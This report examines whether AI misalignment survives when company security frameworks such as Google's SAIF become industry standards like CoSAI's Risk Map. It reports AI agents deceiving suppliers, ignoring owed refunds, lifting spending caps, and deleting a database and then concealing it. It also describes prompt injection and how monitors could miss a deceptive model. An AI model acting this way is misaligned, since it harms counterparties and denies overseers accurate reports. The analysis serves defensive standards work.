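# Whose Threat Model Survives When Company AI Security Frameworks Become Industry Standards

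## What is a threat model, and how does a company's framework become a standard?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish frameworks, which are non-binding sets of risks, controls and practices that other organisations can follow. Some deal with security, such as the theft of a model or the manipulation of its inputs. Others, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In recent years companies have passed some of this material to industry bodies, and governments have drawn on it for codes and laws. A common worry is that the need for agreement among many parties weakens the entries on the most serious risks, above all catastrophic risk (very large harm, such as mass deaths) and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. Testing that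 worry means comparing the documents' threat models, the term security engineers use for a statement of what is being protected and against whom.

### The parts of a threat model

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines a threat model as an account of what designers assume an attacker can do, based on what the attacker knows, how much computing power the attacker has, and how much of the system the attacker controls. The document was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the internet's core protocols. Designers use a threat model to name the threats that concern them and to rule others out of scope, since a determined enough attacker can break nearly any system. The document's own model of the internet deliberately assumes that an attacker can read, delete, alter or forge almost anything sent over the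 network, but that the computers at either end remain secure. It describes defending someone whose computer has been compromised as extraordinarily difficult, and so mostly excludes that case. A later IETF draft argues that protocols must also account for endpoints that are compromised or malicious, or whose interests differ from the user's.

A full threat model therefore has five parts: assets (the things worth protecting), adversaries, the adversaries' abilities, the components that the writers trust, and the exclusions. *Threat modeling in practice*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, includes diagrams, lists of threats, mitigations and assumptions among the usual products of the exercise. The World Wide Web Consortium's draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) has writers of web specifications record the threats that a specification addresses, those it leaves to implementers, those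 beyond its scope, and those that come from technologies it depends on. The guide leaves attackers out of its sample diagram, on the ground that guesses about an attacker's limits blind designers to attacks they did not foresee. Rescorla and Korver take nearly the opposite approach. This difference matters when comparing documents, because if one doesn't list adversaries, most of the information about its threat model is in the trusted components and the exclusions.

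### An email agent, with two lists of threats

A company's accounts department might use an AI agent, a language model with tools that let it act, to read its mailbox, write to suppliers and customers, and pay invoices and refunds. The assets are the money, the mail, the payment credentials and the company's reputation. The designers trust the user, the payment software and the rules that limit payments, and they exclude attacks on those. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) draws much the same distinctions for a similar agent, and it also excludes denial of service.

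Under a threat model in which only outsiders are hostile, attackers still differ in what they control. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes an ordinary attacker with no special access from one who controls content the agent will read, one who tampers with a plugin, and one who has taken over a service the agent relies on. Their main technique is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into an email or a web page and the model treats them as commands. The attacker in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) has a mailbox and a payment key within reach, and their aims include redirecting a payout account and sending a refund to the wrong person. Fraudsters have begun to try prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) described a campaign, observed by Sublime Security in October 2026, in which fake invoices for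 about $88,000 carried invisible instructions for email-reading agents. According to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a fraudster now has to fool only the agent, not a person. Spending caps help only if the agent cannot change them. In a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, covered in PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies and lifted the caps.

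Researchers differ on whether to trust the model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the agents, tools and outside services are all benign, and that the attacker only writes content. *Trident* (2026), a defence for agents, treats the user as trusted and every language model as untrusted. "Untrusted" in this literature means that somebody's text may steer the model, so the harm still starts with an attacker rather than with a misaligned model.

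A threat model may also assume that the AI model itself could pursue unintended aims. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the AI testing company Andon Labs gave each of three models $500, a simulated vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it could. No attacker told them to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time or its reasoning showed deliberate invention, which excludes most honest mistakes. In an earlier round, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI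 Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents running simulated firms at a loss often chose harmful ways to recover the money.

These are simulations, and one could read the conduct as over-literal obedience to an order to make money. That hardly matters for the threat list, since the user did not intend the conduct and no outsider prompted it. Such evidence does not by itself establish the more serious possibility of loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, but developers do plan for it. Singhal (2026) notes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that OpenAI studies whether a model might undermine its safeguards, and that Google DeepMind considers models that interfere with their operators' ability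 to shut them down.

| Threat | If only outsiders are hostile | If the model may also have unintended aims | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment | Listed | Listed | A payment check outside the model; a list of approved payees |
| A tampered plugin steals the payment key | Listed | Listed | Verified software; keys the agent cannot read |
| The agent sends false claims to a supplier | Only on an attacker's instruction | Listed | Spot checks of outgoing mail, whatever the agent has read |
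| The agent ignores refunds that the company owes | Only on an attacker's instruction | Listed | Regular matching of refund requests against payments |
| The agent misleads the person who approves payments | Only on an attacker's instruction | Listed | Original records for the approver; logs the agent cannot edit |
| The agent disables monitoring or copies credentials to keep running | Only on an attacker's instruction | Listed | Separate monitoring; credentials that staff can revoke; tests before release |

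Some controls work against threats on both lists. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a monitor, a small program that runs outside the model and permits only actions the user's request covers. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack episodes, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. Such a program works regardless of why the model proposed the action.

Other defenses are not triggered when there is no attacker. Filters that search for injected instructions, for example, have nothing to find. The same researchers simulated a system that marks a session as tainted after the agent has read untrusted text, and then sends even moderately serious actions to a human reviewer. An email scores 5 on their ten-point severity scale, which is enough for review in a tainted session but below the threshold of 8 in a clean one. A deceptive email that the agent starts unprompted,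 having read nothing from outside, would therefore go out unreviewed. An ignored refund is even harder to catch, because the agent takes no action for the monitor to check.

Human approval belongs on both lists, but it is weak on its own. In the simulation, when no monitor backed up the reviewer, a fully compromised model that kept repeating its requests got severe actions approved in every episode, and in 92.6% of episodes even when the reviewer never tired. The "reviewer" was a formula with assumed error rates, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a small chance of error on each request adds up over many requests. A fixed limit on requests bounded the risk again.

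One kind of failure fits neither list. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that ran a Stockholm café and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, apparently because its earlier orders had dropped out of its working memory. The agent had a budget to spend, but it had no aim of its own and no attacker was involved.

### The security and safety traditions

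Security specialists begin with an attacker, while safety engineers also ask what a system may do when nobody attacks it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks and AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm. It illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line may garble the message, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text that lets Bob detect accidental changes. A forger can compute a new checksum for an altered message, so to protect against forgery Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

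Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives as a safety problem. The adversaries they consider are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, all human. A model that deceives its overseers fits this division poorly, because it calls for the defences one would use against an adversary even though no human adversary exists. A security committee that follows the division can omit deceptive models from its threat model without believing that it has cut anything, because it considers them another group's responsibility. Lin and colleagues think blurred terms dilute research and misdirect policy, and their division is defensible, provided that a safety group somewhere does address deceptive models.

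Singhal draws the line between safety and security differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, as judged by society's current values. Singhal argues that frontier safety frameworks instead enforce limits that the developer wrote, around a single component, which makes them security under another name. He is right about who sets the limits, but relabelling the frameworks doesn't change the threats they list, some of which would be missing from a security document built around human attackers. Titles are a poor guide in any case, since the 2025 International AI Safety Report covers malicious use, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same year.

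### From company practice to standard

The usual path to a standard begins with internal practice, which draws on what a company's engineers know about their own systems, past attacks and near misses. Much of that stays private. Outsiders first see what the company has chosen to include when it publishes a framework. According to Google's *Why SAIF?*, for instance, the company's Secure AI Framework is an "externalization" of an internal one, and other Google practices deal with fairness and safety. Next, the company donates text or software to a shared body such as CoSAI. Adkins and Venables (2024) announced CoSAI in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, with several of Google's competitors among the founders. The company chooses what to donate, so a threat covered only in its other documents is left out.

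The shared body then adopts a charter, whose scope clause defines which subjects the work covers and can exclude a whole class of threats before drafting begins. The W3C guide recommends listing significant known threats in the charter, partly because they help to clarify the scope. A working group then writes the text. Members can add threats from their own experience, and outside reviewers can add more. They can also remove threats. The guide favors a tightly curated list over an exhaustive one and describes a threat without a response as "not actionable". This is sensible for busy programmers, but it makes threats that nobody yet has a good answer to more likely to be cut, including several of the misalignment entries in the table. As a remedy, the guide suggests stating openly that the specification accepts a threat or leaves it out of scope.

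Each release fixes one version of the list, but later versions can restore or remove entries. The list can also change in use. A purchasing department may copy the checklist into contracts without the exclusions, a certifier needs items that an auditor can verify, and legislators add thresholds and duties. Some frameworks become binding without going through a consortium. Singhal notes that California requires large frontier developers to publish their own frameworks and comply with them.

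How much it matters that a shared threat model omits a threat depends on how people use the model. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, gave banks a common threat model in *Enhanced Cyber Threat Model for Financial Services Sector Institutions* (2021). MITRE meant it to supplement the models that each bank keeps for itself. A short shared list does little harm when banks use it that way, but it does more when a buyer or a regulator assumes it is complete.

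The bodies along this path differ in authority. A consortium is a membership body, usually of companies, that develops shared documents or software. OASIS Open, which hosts CoSAI, is one. Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or Europe's CEN-CENELEC, issue standards under recognised procedures. A government code comes from a public authority, which may invite companies to help draft it and may give it legal consequences. Consortia and formal bodies generally work by consensus, meaning agreement without sustained objection as each body's rules define it, but their rules on votes and vetoes vary. A document can also carry a body's name without its members' consensus. The W3C guide, for example, is a draft that one interest group has endorsed but W3C itself and its members have not.

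### Five outcomes for a threat

Five things can happen to a threat between one document and the next. The examples use a hypothetical company that donates a framework for its email agent.

| Outcome | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same asset, adversary and trust assumptions in both texts | Both texts cover hidden instructions in invoices |
| Narrowed | Both wordings, the later one with fewer adversaries, weaker abilities or a higher threshold of harm | The later text covers only payments above $10,000 |
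| Dropped | An earlier version with the threat and the complete later version without it | A draft covers misleading summaries; the release omits them |
| Added | The complete earlier version without the threat and a later one with it | Members contribute an entry on tampered plugins |
| Never offered | A company document that recognises the threat, from before the donation, and the donated text without it | The company's safety policy covers a model that disables monitoring; the donated security framework does not |

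Readers have to match threats by substance, because committees rename them. "Rogue agent" may mean a misaligned model in one text and a hijacked one in another, and a reader who matches the labels would record a threat as kept when the later text had replaced it. An entry that moves to an annex or a companion document from the same body still counts as kept. None of these outcomes establishes a motive. A company may hold back its misalignment policy because it wants no outside rules on the subject, or because the consortium asked only for security material. A threat that a company's lawyers removed before the first publication leaves no public trace, so it falls under none of the five outcomes.

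## What changed when CoSAI took over Google's AI security framework?

Google still publishes the list of AI security risks from its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes the list that grew out of it, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Google launched SAIF in June 2023 as six broad principles, such as extending existing security foundations to AI and automating defences. It later added a map of how developers build an AI system, showing fifteen risks, where each one arises, and the controls that reduce it. Google's *SAIF Map* presents this diagram as central to the framework.

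CoSAI launched at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2024, according to its *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*. Its charter describes Google's framework, SAIF, as "separate from this initiative" and says that Google may contribute parts of it at its own discretion. Fourteen months after the launch, OASIS Open's press release *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (16 September 2025) announced a donation that included the risk map, now the CoSAI Risk Map.

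CoSAI received a copy that its members can change, and Google kept the original, so "took over" is a loose description. In June 2026, Google's *SAIF Risk Map* still listed the same fifteen risks, while CoSAI's list had more than doubled. The introduction to CoSAI's version still refers to Google as "we" in places ("We created the Securing AI Framework").

### Who or what causes the fifteen harms

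Google's *Risks* sorts the risks by who can reduce them: "model creators", who train or develop models, or "model consumers", who build products with them. Sorting them by the cause of the harm instead shows the threat model more clearly.

| Cause of the harm | Risks on Google's list |
|---|---|
| Someone who attacks the system, from outside or as an insider | Data Poisoning; Model Source Tampering; Model Exfiltration; Model Deployment Tampering; Denial of ML Service; Model Reverse Engineering; Insecure Integrated Component; Prompt Injection; Model Evasion |
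| The organisation's own handling of data | Unauthorized Training Data; Excessive Data Handling |
| Either an attacker or an ordinary fault | Sensitive Data Disclosure; Inferred Sensitive Data; Insecure Model Output; Rogue Actions |
| A model that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | None |

The attacks can occur at any stage of a model's life. Someone may corrupt the training data, alter the model's code or weights (the numbers that training produces), or tamper with the software that runs the finished model. A thief may copy the model, or record thousands of its answers and train an imitation on them. Once the model is in use, attackers can overload it, exploit a weak plugin, inject instructions, or alter an input slightly so that the model misreads it. The standard example of an altered input is a sticker on a stop sign that confuses a self-driving car. Google notes that ordinary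 wear on the sign can have the same effect, so the line between attack and accident is not entirely clear.

The remaining six risks don't need an attacker. A company may train on data it has no right to use, or keep more user data than its policies allow. A model may reveal a name it memorised in training, or guess a user's sexual orientation from the pages they follow. A model writing a promotional email may include a link to malware that nobody asked for.

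Google counted breaches of data policy and plain errors as security risks, so a risk with no human attacker could belong on its list. The absence in the last row of the table therefore can't be explained by a rule that security frameworks deal only with attackers, which would be in line with the division Lin and colleagues draw between security and safety.

Catastrophic harm is also missing, at least as a category. Google's entry on model theft lists consequences for intellectual property, security and privacy, and gives the online leak of Meta's Llama model as an example. Those consequences could be severe, but the entry doesn't cover what a thief might do with a model that can help to build weapons. Other entries mention reputation, legal trouble and user trust. These are concerns for companies that use AI, such as banks and retailers, which are a large part of the intended readership.

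### Rogue Actions and its two causes

Rogue Actions is the entry closest to misalignment. Google defines these as unintended actions that an agent takes through its extensions, "whether accidental or malicious". It attributes accidental rogue actions to mistakes in planning a task, in reasoning or in sensing the environment. The randomness of language models makes these actions worse, since small changes in a prompt's wording or order can change what the agent does. Google attributes malicious rogue actions to people who manipulate the model's output through prompt injection, data poisoning or evasion.

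Neither listed cause covers an agent that understands its situation and misbehaves anyway. In Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about past prices. Nobody had injected an instruction, and the model hadn't confused its figures, since it needed the true prices to compute the false ones. Read generously, Rogue Actions could still include this episode, because the opening definition covers any unintended action. But a security team that works from the two listed causes might test only whether the agent makes mistakes and whether outsiders can manipulate it.

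Google also assigns Rogue Actions to model consumers alone, whereas it assigns Prompt Injection to both creators and consumers. The company that deploys the agent is responsible for limiting its permissions, asking users to approve its actions, and checking its output. These are sensible measures against a clumsy or hijacked agent. But if the agent misbehaves because of aims the model acquired during training, the model's creator is best placed to find and correct the problem, and Google's entry gives the creator no responsibility for doing so.

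Google's *Focus on Agents*, a later extension of the map, starts from a similar concern about prompt injection. It covers both an agent's explicit instructions and the data the agent collects passively from its surroundings, and it treats distinguishing trusted commands from other input as a primary security challenge.

### Google DeepMind's separate category for misalignment

Another part of the same company had already put misalignment in a category of its own. In April 2025, five months before the donation, Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. The paper concerns harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, and divides them into four areas:

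- Misuse, in which a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, for instance by helping with a cyberattack on infrastructure.
- Misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.
- Mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it, as when an agent that runs a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, so that a change to any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

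The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, while mistakes have no adversary. The accidental half of Rogue Actions corresponds to mistakes. The malicious half partly resembles misuse, although a person who hides instructions in a web page is usually not the agent's user. SAIF has no counterpart to misalignment or structural risks.

SAIF is for organisations that want to use AI safely this year, while the DeepMind paper is a research agenda for systems more capable than those of its time, so one shouldn't expect them to match. But the paper's approach to misalignment is partly a security approach. Its first line of defence is to train a model that has the intended aims. Its second assumes that this may have failed and limits what a misaligned model can do through monitoring and access control, which security teams already operate. SAIF could have added a third cause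 under Rogue Actions, covering an agent that knowingly departs from its instructions. This would have fitted SAIF's format and used controls it already had.

### What the charter includes, excludes and omits

CoSAI's members set the scope of their work more than a year before they received Google's list. Their charter calls that scope "broad by design". It covers the secure building, integration, deployment and operation of AI systems, to reduce "security risks specific to AI systems" such as model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection, large-scale abuse and several ways of extracting private information. In a membership inference attack, for example, someone works out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

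The charter then excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content generation, and "other topics in the domain of content safety". It doesn't mention misalignment in either the examples or the exclusions, but the examples only illustrate the scope, so misalignment isn't ruled out. A model that disables its monitoring or takes credentials it was not given is arguably a security risk specific to AI systems, and members could add it to the Risk Map without amending the charter. Adding an entry on biased answers would be harder because the charter explicitly excludes bias.

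The charter is less open to some catastrophic risks. If a person asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the usual remedy for this kind of misuse is to make the model refuse. The charter doesn't mention weapons, but the case would probably fall under content safety because a refusal concerns what the model says. The treatment of cyberattacks is mixed. Malware generation is out of scope, yet one of the three founding workstreams was to help defenders counter "the offensive cybersecurity capabilities of current and potential AI models". These positions are consistent if CoSAI prepares the targets of AI-assisted attacks and leaves it to others to stop a model from assisting.

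These exclusions became harder to maintain once models could act. The charter excludes hallucinations, but an agent that acts on one may pay the wrong person, and Google's entry on accidental rogue actions covers such reasoning errors. Google's entry on Insecure Model Output uses the example of a criminal asking a model for a phishing email, a subject the charter excludes by name. CoSAI accepted all fifteen donated entries, even though some fit poorly within the charter's scope.

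The charter also says that CoSAI will work with other bodies to avoid duplication, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. This is some evidence that CoSAI's founders expected someone else to deal with the risks of the most capable models, though the charter doesn't assign misalignment to the Forum or anyone else.

### The agentic principles of July 2025

Two months before the donation, CoSAI published guidance that came closer to addressing misalignment than Google's list did. In the announcement of its Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems, CoSAI (2025) asked that people govern agents and remain accountable for them, that agents have strict limits and fail in planned ways, and that their actions be verifiable from outside. One requirement is "continuous validation of alignment with intended purposes". Such a check could catch an agent that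 had gone wrong by itself, without an attack.

In the announcement, CoSAI also tells designers to prepare for Byzantine failures. In distributed computing, this term describes a component that may behave in any way, including by sending different false reports to different parts of the system. CoSAI adds that agents may fail in "unexpected or adversarial ways". This is the closest the announcement comes to treating a model as an adversary. Designers who prepare for such failures can't rely on an agent's account of its own work, whatever the reason it might be false.

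CoSAI's passage on rogue agents fits hijacked agents better than misaligned ones, so it is weaker evidence of concern about misalignment than it first appears. CoSAI wants incident teams to have procedures for "quarantining rogue agents", but in the same sentence it also mentions reacting faster than threat actors can move through networks of agents and telling manipulated outputs apart from hallucinations.

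"Alignment" is similarly ambiguous. The announcement lists "real-time alignment verification techniques" among the research areas that need immediate attention, which implies that CoSAI's members did not think they had a good method. Elsewhere it refers to alignment with "expected business outcomes" and with the risk tolerance of the people the agent works for. A shop's agent that lies to suppliers might pass a check against business outcomes if it makes a good profit.

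Two practical recommendations change what the threat model treats as trusted. CoSAI warns that too much reliance on human approval produces "control fatigue", and Aljumaily and colleagues likewise found in a simulation that such approval was weak on its own. CoSAI recommends human review for high-risk or unusual events and the use of other AI systems to monitor agents at machine speed, which makes the monitoring system a trusted component. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), which the governing board approved the same month, warns that AI security tools can leak data or be misled by poisoned records, but it doesn't raise the possibility that a monitor might hide misbehavior by the agent it watches.

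That paper as a whole stays closer to the traditional threat model. It declares a "deliberate focus on the security of AI systems" and describes three ways AI changes an organisation's risk: attackers target AI systems, attackers use AI to improve their attacks, and AI systems make decisions inside business processes. The third could have included misaligned models, but the harm CoSAI describes there comes from "compromised models", meaning models that someone has tampered with. The "existential" threats the paper mentions are threats to the survival of the business.

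In its July documents, CoSAI went beyond Google's Rogue Actions entry by asking for continuous checks on agents and for designs that can withstand a deceptive component. It presented these as safeguards, but did not name a model with its own aims as a threat.

### Dropped or never offered?

On 5 November, seven weeks after the donation, CoSAI (2025) completed a document to link its Risk Map to other security frameworks. It lists fifteen risks, all under the names Google uses. None of Google's risks had been removed, and misalignment had not been added.

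The document does make the threat model more explicit. For each risk it records the minimum access that an attacker needs, using nine positions that range from an outsider with no access to a privileged employee, a cloud provider or someone in the supply chain. These examples give an idea of the method:

| Risk | Positions from which an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Outsider; user of the programming interface; ordinary user |
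| Data Poisoning | Supply chain; privileged insider; outside service provider |
| Model Exfiltration | Outsider; privileged insider; infrastructure provider |
| Model Evasion | Outsider; user of the programming interface; ordinary user; person with physical access |
| Rogue Actions | AI agent; user of the programming interface; outsider |

The last row lists "AI agent" as a position from which harm can come. This most naturally means that somebody attacks through an agent, because the field records the access an attacker needs to exploit a weakness, though in principle a misaligned agent could also occupy that position. The document's use of STRIDE, Microsoft's older scheme for classifying software threats, supports the first reading. CoSAI places Rogue Actions under tampering and elevation of privilege, which means gaining more access than intended. Those labels fit manipulation by an attacker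 much better than an agent's mistake.

According to the same document, four of the fifteen risks, including Unauthorized Training Data and Insecure Model Output, have no direct match in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques because they concern "policy/compliance rather than attacks". CoSAI kept all four, which weakens the argument that it could only list attacks.

The list that Google donated therefore left out misalignment, even though Google DeepMind had described the threat in its April paper and its Frontier Safety Framework had addressed deceptive models since February 2025. The November document doesn't strictly rule out that the donated list had a sixteenth entry, on misalignment, which CoSAI's members deleted within seven weeks of receiving it. But Google would then have donated a risk that was missing from its own website, and there is no sign that it did. Consensus among CoSAI's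 members therefore did not dilute Google's position on misalignment.

It is unclear why Google kept the two lists separate. The security engineers behind SAIF and the researchers at DeepMind work on different problems for different readers, and may not have considered merging their lists. SAIF also emphasizes companies that deploy models, which may have been a reason to leave out misalignment, since those companies cannot retrain a model they rent. Google may instead have wanted to keep misalignment out of outside rules. The documents are consistent with all of these explanations.

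### The twenty-one additions

CoSAI's list of risks then grew quickly. The charter had three workstreams, but CoSAI's official GitHub page describes four, the fourth devoted to agents. By October 2025, its members had divided the map's single box for agents and plugins into a reasoning core, external tools, memory, retrieved documents and other parts. A June 2026 copy of CoSAI's repository, hosted on a mirror, has a table of 35 controls and the risks each addresses. The table lists 36 risks, including the original 15. CoSAI's full list may be longer, because the table includes only risks that a specific control addresses.

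The names and the attached controls indicate what the additions cover.

| Subject | Risks added to Google's fifteen |
|---|---|
| Agents' identity and authority | Shadow and Unknown Agents (nobody has registered them); Stale Agent Identity Binding (credentials outlast a change to the agent); Cross-Tenant Credential Propagation (one customer's credentials work in another's system); Agent Delegation Chain Opacity (it is unclear who authorised a task that agents passed along); Agentic Delegation Confused Deputy (an agent uses its wider permissions for someone who lacks them) |
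| Tools and connections | Tool Registry Tampering; Tool Source Provenance; Zombie and Shadow MCP Servers (forgotten or unregistered servers that give agents tools through the Model Context Protocol); MCP Transport Hijacking; Orchestrator Route Hijacking (requests go to an unauthorised model) |
| Corrupted files and data | Malicious Loader Deserialization (code that runs when software opens a model file); Adapter PEFT Injection (malicious add-on weights); Prompt-Response Cache Poisoning; Retrieval and Vector Store Poisoning; Evaluation and Benchmark Manipulation |
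| Leaks and privacy | Accelerator and System Side Channels (hardware behaviour reveals data); Covert Channels in Model Outputs; Federated and Distributed Training Privacy; Excessive Data Handling During Inference |
| Runaway use and cost | Runaway Agent Tool Loops; Economic Denial of Wallet (heavy use that runs up the victim's bill) |

This is a considerable expansion, and most of it concerns agents or the software around them. The November document noted that OWASP's list of language model risks had an entry on weaknesses in vector databases, which AI systems use to look up documents, and that CoSAI had no equivalent. By June, CoSAI had added an entry on poisoning those databases. Comparison with other lists is one way to close gaps, and it works well for threats that other security groups have already named.

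Three additions could be mistaken for entries on misalignment. One of them, Runaway Agent Tool Loops, can happen without an attacker, and its main control stops an agent after a fixed number of steps or before its working memory fills up. Such a limit might have stopped the Stockholm café agent from ordering too many rubber gloves, but the over-ordering was a mistake, not misalignment.

The entry Evaluation and Benchmark Manipulation could in theory include a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But the only control specific to that entry protects data, models and code from alteration, using methods such as digital signatures. A signature can show that nobody changed the test questions, but not whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. Covert Channels in Model Outputs comes closer to covering a deceptive model. If a model hid messages in its answers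 for another copy of itself, an output filter could remove some of them even if nobody knew why they were there. Nothing in the table suggests that CoSAI considered the model itself as the sender.

CoSAI's table also adds a fourth control, agent observability, to Google's three for Rogue Actions. This means logging an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning so that people can audit them. Together with limits on permissions, logging would constrain a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one, much as DeepMind's second line of defence would. However, a deceptive model may not record its real reasons. Integrity checks have a similar limit. CoSAI points out that a model can pass them while the agent built around it has drifted from its registered configuration. The model and the agent can also both match their records exactly even though the model was already misaligned when it was registered.

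Responsibility for Rogue Actions has hardly changed since Google's version, although CoSAI replaced the two roles of model creator and model consumer with seven, including a "model provider". CoSAI assigns the four controls that name Rogue Actions to the companies that build, host or deploy the agent and, in one case, to the end user. It assigns none to the model provider, whose duties for this risk come only from general measures such as red teaming (simulated attacks) and incident response. A company could therefore follow every control specific to Rogue Actions without anyone having examined what goals the model learned in training.

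At least one leading member, Cisco, has described risks much closer to misalignment than anything named in CoSAI's table. Cisco's Omar Santos co-chairs CoSAI's governing board with Google's David LaBianca. *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduces the second version of Cisco's AI security taxonomy, which adds a category called Agentic Autonomy Failures with three techniques and eight subtechniques. Cisco, a security company writing for security teams, says an agent can widen its own permissions, replace its goal, or game the metric people use to judge its success. The charter allows Cisco to contribute the category to CoSAI, just as it allowed Google to contribute SAIF.

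## Do other shared AI security documents count a misaligned model as a threat?

CoSAI's table has no entry for a misaligned model, but three of five other shared security documents cover the threat in their current text. The publisher of a fourth is writing a supplement on closely related risks. The fifth, MITRE ATLAS, deals with attackers.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists the most serious security risks in AI agents. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a much longer catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. In the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to secure agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, maintains a list of controls called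 the AI Controls Matrix and announced a supplement to it in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote guidance on agents.

| Document | Origin | Wording closest to misalignment | Attacker needed? | Largest harm | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP) | More than 100 contributors; December 2025 | An agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" | No | Lost production data; outages that spread from agent to agent | Narrow permissions, monitoring for drift, red teaming |
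| ATLAS (MITRE) | MITRE, Microsoft and other companies; 2020 | None; tactics describe what "the adversary is attempting" | Yes | No ranking by size; the 2020 launch stressed confidentiality, integrity and availability | 26 mitigations in the September 2025 release |
| Request for information (NIST) | US government; January 2026 | "Uncompromised models" that "pursue misaligned objectives" | No | Catastrophic harm, for example through biological or nuclear weapons | Requires none; asks about model safeguards, human approval, monitoring and rollback |
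| AI Controls Matrix and planned annex (Cloud Security Alliance) | Industry nonprofit; matrix 2025, annex due December 2027 | "Loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behavior" (annex) | No, for the annex | Irreversible harm to society as a whole | 247 control objectives; planned tests of approvals, kill switches and rollback |
| Guidance on agents (Australian Signals Directorate) | Six agencies from five countries | Agents may "pursue their objectives in ways developers did not anticipate" | No | Damage to national security and critical infrastructure | Low-risk tasks only, least privilege, continuous monitoring |

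CAISI's text is a set of questions, not a standard, but it belongs in the comparison because the answers will inform voluntary guidelines and the questions show what the office considers part of agent security.

### Two meanings of "rogue agent"

The tenth entry on OWASP's list is Rogue Agents. When they launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". A month later, in the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) described a rogue agent as one that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and acts independently as an insider threat, a term security teams use for people who abuse access they legitimately hold. He gave three causes: repeated injections, compromised components, and behavioural drift, which doesn't need an attacker.

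His example doesn't have one either. A coding agent from the software company Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. It is debatable whether this was misalignment in the strict sense. The deletion began with a hallucination, which would count as a mistake under Google DeepMind's classification, but the concealment looks more like knowingly acting against the developer's intent. Sotiropoulos discourages dramatic readings. One of his slides is titled "'Deceptive' Behaviours not a Terminator Movie" and links such conduct to over-optimisation.

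A summary chart in the slides words the entry differently, describing rogue agents as "compromised or malicious". The chart is labelled "Release Candidate", so its wording may come from an earlier draft. If so, the entry became more explicit about misalignment during a public review whose expert board included people from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco. One would expect the opposite if consensus weakened the wording on such risks. But both wordings appear in the same set of slides, and the difference may just be loose drafting.

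The Australian-led guidance also has an entry called "Rogue agents", but it uses the term for agents that an attacker has taken over, for instance through stolen credentials or a tampered supply chain. The agencies discuss misalignment under two other headings, "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" and "Deceptive behaviour". Their example of the first is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. Under the second, they warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or may conceal vulnerabilities it finds.

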